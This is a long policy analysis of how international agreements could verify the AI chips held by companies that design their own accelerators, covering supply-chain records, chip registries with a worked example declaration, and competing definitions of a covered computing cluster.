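# Verifying the compute of AI developers that design and operate their own chips under international agreements

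## In-house AI chips and the records they leave

Verifying AI compute means checking from outside how many AI chips a company or country holds and what those chips do. States that agreed to limit or monitor AI development would need such checks because each would want evidence that the others were complying. No such agreement exists. Proposals for one often start with chips because developers train and run the largest AI models on many thousands of them, and hardware is easier to count than software.

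Sales are the obvious place to start counting chips, because the buyer and seller both record each deal and an inspector can compare their books. Several of the largest owners now design chips for their own data centers, but these chips generally still leave sales records. Google, the largest owner, buys the chips it designs from another company. However, outsiders often can't see the sale to the company that finally runs the chip.

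### The chips and the unit

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. A merchant chip is an accelerator designed for sale to other companies, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). An in-house chip is one a company designs, or has others design, for its own operations. The main examples are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Both companies are hyperscalers, meaning they are among the few firms that run the largest cloud data centers.

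Accelerators differ so much in power that a bare count of them means little. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a leading merchant chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates of the world's AI hardware, defines the unit in Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership. For a fleet with *n* chips of each type, the sum is:

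$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here *r* is the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. "Dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. A TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit rating.

A chip's H100e figure depends on the number format used for the comparison. Epoch AI counts the Siyuan 590, a merchant chip from the Chinese company Cambricon, as 0.26 H100e based on its reported 8-bit rating. Dividing its reported 16-bit rating by the H100's gives about 0.35, a third more. An agreement that set a limit in H100e would therefore have to specify the format. All H100e figures below follow Epoch's 8-bit method. The unit also leaves out memory and software. Epoch considers it most accurate for training,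 where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and rougher for other work.

### A merchant chip, from design to data hall

Nvidia designs its GPUs and sends the designs to TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC prints many copies of the processor on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Other companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into the finished accelerator. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that the foundry completes the wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before it ships.

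Each of these firms keeps its own records. The foundry records how many wafers it made, for whom, and how many good dies they yielded. The memory makers record how many stacks they sold to each customer, and the packaging firm records how many units it started and finished. Nearly all of this is private. TSMC publishes its quarterly wafer revenue by generation of manufacturing process, without saying which customer paid for what, and does not disclose its packaging capacity. Nvidia's balance sheet is more useful. The company reported $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, divided into raw materials, half-finished goods and finished goods, from which an analyst can roughly estimate the chips Nvidia had built but not yet sold.

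The sale itself leaves the best-known record. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given unit totals through October 2025, excluding China, of 4 million chips of the generation that includes the H100 and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell. But according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership, much Nvidia hardware reaches its final owner through distributors and server manufacturers, such as Dell or Supermicro, which mount the GPUs in servers and sell the servers. Nvidia books its revenue when it delivers to this immediate customer, so the buyer in its records may not be the operator, and an inspector would also need the server maker's records. Customs authorities hold a further record if the goods cross a border.

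Finally, the operator receives the servers, enters them in its asset register and mounts them in racks in a data hall. Technicians connect them through the interconnect, the links and switches that let many accelerators work on one task. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery, so counts of chips sold and chips running will differ on any given day, even if both are honest. The operator keeps the serial numbers, rack positions, power readings and logs of the jobs each machine has run.

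Many unrelated companies handle each Nvidia GPU, which helps a verifier. An operator could easily falsify its own asset register to hide ten thousand GPUs, but the records at the server maker, Nvidia and the foundry would remain.

### An in-house chip on the same path

A TPU follows much of the same path. TSMC makes the processor, a memory company supplies the HBM, and the package is assembled on the same kind of line. The difference is that a design partner works between Google and the foundry. A design partner is a chip company that turns the owner's design into something a foundry can manufacture, and it often orders the production as well. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, Google designs the high-level architecture, and Broadcom does the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google.

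So there is a sale, with an invoice at Broadcom and a matching purchase at Google. But TSMC's customer for these wafers is Broadcom, so an inspector who searched TSMC's order book for Google's name could miss them. The sale is also hard to identify in public documents. Broadcom reports a single revenue figure for AI semiconductors, which combines accelerators for several customers with networking equipment. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, and its published capital spending includes them with buildings, Nvidia chips and everything else. Epoch notes that Google's inventory doesn't help either, because outside partners make the chips.

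Amazon's chip supply chain is harder to trace. Amazon owns its chip designer, Annapurna Labs, so it does more of the design in-house. Its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. Epoch cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. Part of that gap is the profit a merchant seller would take. Estimating Amazon's chip count from partner revenue at merchant chip prices would therefore give far too low a number.

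Outsiders have already overestimated this fleet. In early January 2026, Epoch used data-center evidence and analysts' reports to estimate that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. The next month, Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, and the error came to light only because Amazon volunteered the number. This is one case, and Epoch has since changed its method, but it gives an idea of how wrong a careful outsider can be without access to the invoices.

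Google now sells TPUs as well as using them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would offer TPU systems to outside customers, including the AI developer Anthropic, with demand for at least a million chips. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the cloud unit's growth in the third quarter of 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom was by then also shipping TPU v7s for Anthropic. Estimating how many TPUs Google itself has therefore requires subtracting the chips that went elsewhere from the total made.

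Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, sells them to other Chinese companies and runs some in its own data centers. Some records of their production are abroad, because Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported HBM until the United States and its partners tightened export controls. Alibaba designs accelerators through its subsidiary T-Head, runs them in its own cloud and supplies some to outside customers. Both companies' customers keep their own accounts, but these customers are mostly Chinese firms, and a foreign inspector could examine their accounts only with Beijing's consent.

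The table shows how much of the whole path each of six companies covers. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) is the main source for Microsoft and Meta, whose own chips are still secondary to the chips they buy from Nvidia.

| Company and chip | Design | Sale to others | Ownership and operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, TPU | Own architecture; Broadcom as main design partner | Yes, as complete systems; also rents out capacity | Owns most TPUs made to the end of 2025 and runs them in its own data centers |
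| Amazon, Trainium | Own subsidiary, with help from Marvell and Alchip | Mainly rents out capacity | Owns and runs the fleet, much of it for Anthropic |
| Microsoft, Maia | Own design, with Marvell as partner | Uses the chips to provide services | Owns and runs a small fleet; relies mainly on Nvidia |
| Meta, MTIA | Own design, with Broadcom as partner | No; has no cloud business | Runs hundreds of thousands of chips, most of them weak; relies mainly on Nvidia |
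| Huawei, Ascend | Own design | Yes, mainly within China | Runs some itself; customers run others |
| Alibaba, T-Head chips | Own subsidiary | Yes | Runs chips in its own cloud; customers run others |

No company in the table manufactures its own advanced processors at TSMC's scale, and all of them depend on outside suppliers for memory or did until recently, so even the most integrated company leaves records with suppliers.

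### How much compute is at stake

In-house chips provide a large share of the world's AI compute, and Google holds most of that share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Nvidia still supplied most of the other hyperscalers' compute.

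Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. The Chinese figure covers chips bought through official channels and excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch now estimates separately, and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

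These figures are estimates based on revenue reports, guesses about prices and the work of industry analysts, and they are sometimes revised. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an April 2026 correction to the world total, which had been too high by about a million H100e, or 5%, because Epoch had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category of "other" owners. The error was about as large as China's entire share. Epoch also uses "ownership" loosely, crediting a fleet to the technology company that controls it even where a joint venture or outside investors hold part of the legal title.

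The figures also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates on its *AI chips* page that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about half of Google's entire TPU stock nine months earlier. A treaty baseline taken from the previous year's estimates would be badly out of date when the treaty was signed.

### Number, location and use

A verifier most needs to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are doing. Ownership shares do not establish any of these, and each requires separate evidence.

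Epoch's data on location, for instance, come from customs records and domestic production figures. They suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American figure is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, since the first is for a country and the second is for five companies that also build data centers abroad. China's 10% is about double its share by ownership, but the two estimates differ in method and coverage, so the whole difference can't be attributed to hidden or foreign-owned chips.

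How much compute a developer uses is even harder to infer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's most advanced models, had about 1.6 million H100e available in December 2025, with a range of 1 to 2.5 million. Even a perfect count of Google's chips would have overstated this capacity about threefold, because Google rented some of its chips to cloud customers and used the rest for products such as search and advertising. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e through its cloud providers but owned very little hardware, so a count of the chips in its name would have missed almost all of the compute behind its models.

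An invoice from Broadcom can show that Google paid for a chip, but not that the chip is still in the data hall where the carrier delivered it. Even an inspector who finds the chip running there does not know whether it is ranking advertisements or training a new model.

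## What an owner should declare

Arms control agreements often begin with a declaration, in which each side lists what it holds and where, so that inspectors have a count to check. For AI compute, the declaration could be a chip account, a running record of an owner's accelerators. It starts with an opening stock, adds the chips that arrive, subtracts those that leave and ends with a closing stock. Owners would file their accounts in a chip registry, a database held by a regulator or treaty body.

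### From nuclear accounts to a chip register

The idea of declaring chips comes from nuclear safeguards. States that promise not to build nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts this system to AI chips. Its annex describes a hypothetical agreement under which states would report the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip in their territory, along with the machines that make such chips. Chip factories, data centers, storage depots and the plants that destroy old chips would keep accounts. Powerful chips could be only at these sites or, for a limited time, in transit. Baker calls the scheme "not a policy suggestion". He wanted to show that methods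 with a track record in nuclear arms control could verify such an agreement.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes detecting forbidden training runs by inspecting a random sample of each developer's chips. Inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't listed, so the scheme depends on a complete directory of chip owners. A consortium of governments would monitor the chip factories. Each company that handled the wafers, dies and finished chips would take custody in turn, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, the consortium would record its number under that owner's name, then update the entry if the owner resold or damaged the chip.

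The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has since taken up the idea. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a registry of who owns each chip and where it is. They estimate, with low confidence, that governments could set one up in under a year if they had political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks.

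MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would make the registry a legal duty. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters above 16 H100 equivalents, listing each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their interconnect and their serial numbers "where available". States would also have to gather these clusters into declared facilities. Companies would keep ownership, and large data centers could mostly stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely.

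### The lines of the account

These proposals give the outline of a registry and leave most of the individual entries open. Ordinary stock accounting can supply them. An account would cover one chip model over one period, such as a quarter, with a column for each site. For the company as a whole:

$$\text{closing stock} = \text{opening stock} + \text{received} - \text{sold} - \text{destroyed}$$

Moves between the company's own sites cancel out in this total, but they change the figure for each site.

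The opening stock is normally the previous quarter's closing stock. The first declaration is harder because no earlier account exists. Scher and Thiergart note that owners already have millions of AI chips and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. The first declaration is easier for a company that designs its own chips, because it or its design partner ordered them all. It can start from the total ever made and subtract those it has sold or destroyed, which gives inspectors a number to compare with production records.

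Chips are added to the account from the packaging plant, and each entry should give the plant, date, batch and number of good chips. The account should also separate chips received from chips installed, because chips may have to wait for a site. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company's sales forecast reflected the availability of data center sites.

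When chips move between sites, the number the sender subtracts must match the number the receiver adds, with a separate line for chips in transit at the end of the quarter. A sale moves chips to the buyer's account. A lease can put chips in a customer's building without changing who owns them. Renting out computing time changes neither the chips' location nor their owner. Apple, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence, for example, use TPUs through Google's cloud, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*, and those chips stay in Google's account.

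The MIRI draft counts a broken, surplus or retired chip as working until the treaty body certifies its destruction. Without this rule, an owner could report ten thousand working chips as scrap and ship them to an undeclared site. But operators would need permission to salvage parts from dead boards, and returning a failed chip to the manufacturer for repair would count as a transfer. Baker suggests that a compulsory storage period before destruction might also work, because the chips would be obsolete by the time they were removed from the declared inventory.

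An owner should also declare spares and engineering samples. Spares are working chips that an operator keeps to replace ones that fail. Engineering samples are early chips that a designer orders to test a new chip model before mass production. A company that only buys merchant chips may have few samples or none, but a company with its own chip program receives them with every new chip model. Some samples will be too faulty to use, but others may run the same programs as the final product.

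### Why an in-house account starts at production

A company that buys merchant chips can reasonably begin its account with the purchase, because the seller's account covers the chips until then and the sale appears in both accounts.

An in-house chip may never change hands in this way. Huawei and Alibaba each design chips and run data centers within one corporate group, so a chip can go from the packaging plant to the data hall as an internal transfer. If the account began at the data center, the group could send part of each batch to an undeclared building and those chips would never be recorded. Broadcom does sell Google its TPUs. But *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026), an analysis in the Japanese business publication Toyo Keizai, reports that Broadcom has only six custom accelerator customers, and depending on so few buyers makes it a less independent witness than a supplier with thousands.

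Even the packaging plant is a late place to start counting, because a company can buy processor dies, store them for months and package them when it chooses. The number of finished chips would then jump without warning. The MIRI draft therefore calls for monitoring production from the fabrication of processors and HBM through to installation. The owner would list its unfinished dies and memory stacks separately, without counting them as chips.

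### Numbering, coverage, timing and secrecy

Each line of the account needs a supporting list of individual chips, each with a unique number. Nvidia numbers its own GPUs, so the companies that run them do not control the numbering. An owner that designs its own chips, or its design partner, usually does control it. Such an owner could give two chips the same number, declare one and hide the other, and an inspector who found the declared chip would see nothing wrong.

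The treaty body could make this harder by issuing the numbers itself. It would send the packaging plant a block of numbers for each batch, and the owner would have to account for every one, including those on chips that failed testing. Someone could still copy a label, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand deliberate cheating. They describe two stronger identifiers: a secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip, and a physical unclonable function, which derives the chip's identity from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. They estimate that secure identifiers would take one to three years and might require new or modified chips. If an agreement were signed before then, the treaty body would probably have to accept owners' numbers for chips already in service, issue its own for new chips, and test both groups on site.

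The agreement also needs a rule for which chips to cover. Nvidia publishes its GPUs' specifications to help sell them. A company that uses a chip only in its own data centers has less reason to publish, and outsiders may not know how fast the chip is or even that it exists. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria used in American export controls, which are a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether its maker markets it for data centers. The last criterion doesn't help with chips that are never marketed. The MIRI draft covers chips designed primarily for AI, names TPUs as an example and leaves the exact definition to an annex.

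A better rule might require owners to declare every processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), file a confidential data sheet for each model, and apply for an exemption if the chip has nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues note that current AI chips differ from other chips in having a large amount of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. The agreement would still need a performance threshold, because a designer could build an accelerator without HBM.

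The data sheet should give the chip's peak speed in every number format, because the MIRI draft defines its H100 equivalent by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit ratings. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so a fleet of chips that run equally fast in both would count as twice as large under the draft as under Epoch AI's ratings.

Under the MIRI draft, states would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, which the treaty body would have to approve. Ninety days is a long time between updates at the recent pace of TPU shipments, and two weeks' notice is too long for routine repairs. If 4% of a 500,000-chip fleet failed each year, an illustrative rate, the owner would have to replace about 55 chips a day. It would make more sense for owners to report large shipments in advance, log small replacements daily and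 balance the whole account each quarter.

Baker also proposes a rule from nuclear practice, under which sites would keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them out again. Otherwise, whenever an inspector asked to see a particular chip, the operator could claim that it had just left.

The first deadline also depends on the size of the owner. The draft's main text gives states 120 days to find and register all their covered clusters, but its appendix allows up to two years to find the smallest. Clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents come under monitoring on the first day, so every hyperscaler would have to be ready when the treaty took effect.

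Much of this information is sensitive. Batch records can reveal a factory's yield, the share of its chips that work. Samples reveal future products, and site lists could help a spy or a military planner. States have accepted similar risks before. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons included a classified exchange of site coordinates and diagrams, according to Scher and colleagues. A chip registry could likewise publish national totals and restrict site and batch records to the treaty body.

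Serial numbers are harder to keep secret. An owner could add a secret random value to each one and file a hash of the result, a short code that by itself reveals nothing about the number. Shavit proposes hashes to keep training records private. In a chip registry, however, the random values would keep the treaty body from noticing that two owners had listed the same chip. The body should therefore hold the actual numbers, even if other governments see only samples.

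### Who declares: the Anthropic purchase

The proposals differ on who should file the declaration. Shavit's directory lists owners, while Baker assigns accounts to facilities. Scher and Thiergart give the duty to "AI chip owners / data center operators", which works when the owner and operator are the same company. In the MIRI draft, owners report to their own government, which then files the register.

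Anthropic's TPU purchase splits these roles among several companies. New Indian reports that Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPU racks from Broadcom, $10 billion in one order and $11 billion in another for delivery in late 2026. Google designed the chips, Broadcom sells the racks, Anthropic uses them, and another company may own the building. Tan has said that Broadcom helps create financing for its AI customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026), so the legal owner of some of the racks could be a lender or leasing company.

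Anthropic also rents TPUs from Google's cloud. The table shows who would declare each group of chips under four simple rules.

| Who must declare | Racks bought through Broadcom | TPUs rented from Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | Google | Google |
| The legal owner | Anthropic, or a finance company | Google |
| The host | Whoever operates the building | Google |
| The user | Anthropic | Anthropic |

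If one country attributed chips to their legal owner and another to their host, the same chips could be counted twice or not at all. Outside estimates have a similar problem. In the method published in April 2026, Epoch AI credited every TPU to Google and planned to revisit this once Broadcom began selling them to customers such as Anthropic.

An inspector would need the actual number of chips, but public reports give money and power instead. Tan said in March 2026 that Broadcom was "off to a very good start" in supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPU capacity that year, according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026). Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1 gigawatt would supply about 770,000 chips, while at 1.7 kilowatts each it would supply about 600,000.

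Deliveries have begun. Toyo Keizai reports that Broadcom shipped large volumes of TPU v7s to both Anthropic and Google between May and July 2026. The report gives no unit count, so it is unclear how much of the $21 billion order has arrived. More than half of the order by value was not due until late in the year.

Later deals are larger. According to Verdict, an April filing says Anthropic will have access to about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, partly through Google's cloud and partly through TPUs supplied by Broadcom. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that in June Tan mentioned an April agreement for another 5 gigawatts. The two figures may not describe the same contract. By September, according to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic planned to add 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 more in 2028.

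The host should file the main declaration because it controls the building, can let inspectors in and falls under the laws of the country where the chips are. But a host that rents out space may not know what is inside a tenant's racks, so the legal owner should file a matching list of serial numbers. That list would also let the treaty body track chips between hosts. The previous holder would remain responsible for a shipment until the new host signed for it, as in Shavit's chain of custody. The host should also name the main user in its declaration, although a user that only rents time would not add chips to the count.

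Google and Broadcom would still have to report how many TPUs they had made, including those Google never owned. The treaty text in the MIRI draft explicitly covers TPUs. The draft's appendix suggests collecting sales records from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei, several startups and the large server makers, but it does not name Google, Amazon or Broadcom. Inspectors who collected records only from the named companies would find no record of Anthropic's purchase.

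### A specimen declaration

Consider an invented company, Alder, that designs an accelerator with 1.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed. Alder runs two data centers, North and South, and a storage depot. It also leases some chips to customers, who keep them in their own buildings. Its account for one quarter might look like this:

| Line | North | South | Depot | With lessees | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
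| Opening stock | 120,000 | 60,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 200,000 |
| Received from packaging | 0 | 0 | +50,000 | 0 | +50,000 |
| Engineering samples received | 0 | 0 | +200 | 0 | +200 |
| Moves between own sites | +14,000 | +28,000 | −42,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sent out on lease | 0 | 0 | −2,000 | +2,000 | 0 |
| Sold | 0 | 0 | −5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Failed chips sent to depot | −900 | −400 | +1,300 | 0 | 0 |
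| Certified destroyed | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| **Closing stock** | **133,100** | **87,600** | **9,500** | **14,000** | **244,200** |

A second table gives the condition of the closing stock:

| Condition | North | South | Depot | With lessees | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Installed | 131,600 | 72,000 | 0 | 14,000 | 217,600 |
| Awaiting installation | 0 | 14,800 | 4,000 | 0 | 18,800 |
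| Spares | 1,500 | 800 | 2,700 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Failed, not yet destroyed | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Engineering samples | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| **Total** | **133,100** | **87,600** | **9,500** | **14,000** | **244,200** |

Alder would list its unfinished stock separately. Suppose it began the quarter with 40,000 processor dies at the packaging plant, and the foundry delivered 72,000 more. The plant used 51,000, one per chip, and produced the 50,200 good chips in the account. The other 800 failed testing and stayed at the plant for supervised destruction. The plant would still have 61,000 unused dies, enough for another quarter's production even if the foundry delivered nothing.

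Because the host makes the main declaration, the treaty body would count 230,200 chips at Alder's own sites. It would count the 14,000 leased chips from the lessees' filings and use Alder's list only to confirm them.

The second table also shows that a count of installed chips would miss 24,100 working chips that Alder has in storage or awaiting installation, equal to about 36,000 H100e. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about training speed, a cluster of that size would take about eight hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a single training run.

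## Deciding which machines count as one cluster

A chip account shows how many accelerators an owner holds. But training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so the parties to an agreement also need to know how many chips can work together. They need a lower size limit too, because inspectors can't visit every university laboratory that owns a few servers. A cluster definition meets both needs by stating when separate machines count as one cluster, so that the agreement can apply only to clusters above a certain size.

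Definitions of a cluster usually combine three tests. A capacity test sets a minimum for the chips' combined speed. A location test counts chips together if they are in the same building or data center. A link test counts chips together if data can move between them faster than a set rate, usually in gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

### Two written definitions

The MIRI draft treaty applies to a "covered chip cluster". Scher and colleagues define this as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, whose computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

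- they "are physically co-located";
- they have "inter-node aggregate bandwidth" above 25 Gbit/s, meaning the sum of the bandwidth between separate hosts or chassis;
- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

The capacity limit is 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would be a covered cluster, as would a pod of 32 TPU v6e chips.

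Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that ordinary people would not cross by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centers. They also wanted groups below the limit to be too slow for forbidden work. The draft requires monitoring of training runs at 10²² operations and allows at most 10²⁴ for one run. On their assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the maximum.

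The memory limit covers chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. Alibaba's M890 accelerator has 144 gigabytes, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race*, so nine would exceed the limit whatever their speed.

The United States once had a far higher threshold. In Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), President Biden told the Commerce Department to make owners of large computing clusters report each cluster's location and computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the rule covered a cluster only if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI". "Transitively" means that if machine A connects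 to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the same cluster.

In September 2024 the department proposed a new definition in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal dropped the single-datacenter condition, raised the link-speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and kept the 10²⁰ figure. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was finalized.

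The order's definition applies only when a cluster meets every condition, so an owner could avoid it by, for example, splitting a cluster between two data centers. The MIRI draft covers chips above the size limit if they meet any one of its three conditions, so two racks in one building count together even if no cable joins them.

### How many chips make 10²⁰

The order did not say which number format to use for its 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ dense operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and half as many in 16-bit, so the threshold in H100s is:

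$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.98\times10^{15}} \approx 50{,}000 \text{ (8-bit)} \qquad \frac{10^{20}}{0.99\times10^{15}} \approx 100{,}000 \text{ (16-bit)}$$

Other gaps in the wording widened the range. Nvidia also advertises a rate that assumes the chip can skip zeros. This is double the dense rate, so by that figure 25,000 H100s would have been enough. An owner who counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation could have argued that it took 200,000 in 16-bit. The 2024 proposal closed both gaps by specifying "without sparsity" and counting a multiply-add as two operations, but it still didn't name a number format.

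Even the largest pod of Google's in-house TPU v7 chip, Ironwood, would have fallen below the order's threshold. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 9,216 chips per pod, each performing 4,614 trillion operations per second in 8-bit or 2,307 trillion in 16-bit. A pod therefore reaches 42.5 exaflops in 8-bit (43% of the threshold) or 21.3 in 16-bit (21%), where an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second. Google would have needed to connect three pods to cross the threshold in 8-bit, or five in 16-bit.

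The pod is equivalent to about 21,500 H100s in either format, because both chips run twice as fast in 8-bit. This is a good reason to write a threshold in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than raw operations, as long as the agreement also fixes the format. Under the MIRI draft, the pod is more than 1,300 times the limit, and seven of its chips would be enough to form a covered cluster.

The choice of number format matters more for the next generation. Amin Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives 121 exaflops for a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, Google's new training model. Tom's Hardware identifies this as a 4-bit figure. Under a literal reading, the order would have covered a single such pod. If the chip runs half as fast in 8-bit, as is common, the pod would reach only about 60 exaflops, well short of the order's threshold.

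### Pods, UltraServers and supernodes

Both definitions treat the network as separate from the computers it connects, but the two are harder to distinguish in recent AI systems. Chip designers build their own interconnects, which join dozens or thousands of accelerators so tightly that software can use them as one machine. Google calls such a group a pod, Amazon an UltraServer, and Chinese companies usually a supernode.

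Google puts four Ironwood chips on a board and 16 boards in a rack, according to the hardware site Wccftech, so a full pod of 9,216 chips fills 144 racks. Optical circuit switches connect the racks by steering light from one fiber to another, which lets Google change which racks are directly linked without moving a cable. Google Cloud also offers Ironwood in pods of 256 chips.

According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon's Trainium3 UltraServer joins 144 chips and reaches 0.36 exaflops at 8-bit precision, or about 180 H100e. It would take about 276 UltraServers to reach 10²⁰ operations per second, but they are meant to be combined into larger clusters. Amazon had roughly 500,000 of the earlier Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic at its Project Rainier site in Indiana by October 2025. The planned Trainium4 will support a version of Nvidia's interconnect, so one cluster could mix Amazon's chips with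 Nvidia's. An inspector would then need both companies' chip records to work out the cluster's capacity.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware rates each chip at roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which puts the system at about 310 H100e in that format. CnTechPost reports that Alibaba's Panjiu AL128 server joins 128 M890s through an interconnect chip that Alibaba designed itself.

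The table compares each system's memory with the MIRI draft's limit of 1.28 terabytes.

| System | Accelerators | Total memory (terabytes) | Multiple of the draft's limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba Panjiu AL128 | 128 | 18 | 14 |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 21 | 16 |
| Google Ironwood, small pod | 256 | 49 | 38 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 | 38 |
| Google Ironwood, full pod | 9,216 | 1,770 | about 1,400 |

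A single unit of any of these systems would be a covered cluster, so the draft's lower limit is easy to apply to them. The upper boundary is much less clear. A TPU 8t belongs to a pod of up to 9,600 chips, but Google's Virgo network can connect up to 134,000, according to Tom's Hardware. AlgeriaTech's *What Google Actually Announced at Next ’26* gives 134,000 as the limit for one data center and says the network can extend to more than a million chips across several. An owner could reasonably describe the same chip as part of a cluster of 9,600, 134,000 or more than a million chips.

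The choice of grouping doesn't matter if the agreement only requires owners to register their clusters, because all these groups are far above 16 H100e. It would matter a great deal if the agreement capped cluster size or assigned inspectors by size.

### Choosing which link to measure

A link test needs to specify which links count. An Ironwood chip connects to its neighbors through Google's own interconnect, while its host computer also has an ordinary network connection to the rest of the data center. The order's test applied to "data center networking", so an owner could have argued that it covered only the ordinary network, kept those connections below 100 Gbit/s, and still trained a model across the whole pod over the interconnect. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting bandwidth between hosts, whatever technology carries it.

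The published speeds are also confusing. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) quotes Google's figure of 9.6 terabits per second for the Ironwood interconnect, while Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, gave 1.2 "Tbps". The first figure is exactly eight times the second, and a byte is eight bits, so the second is probably in terabytes per second.

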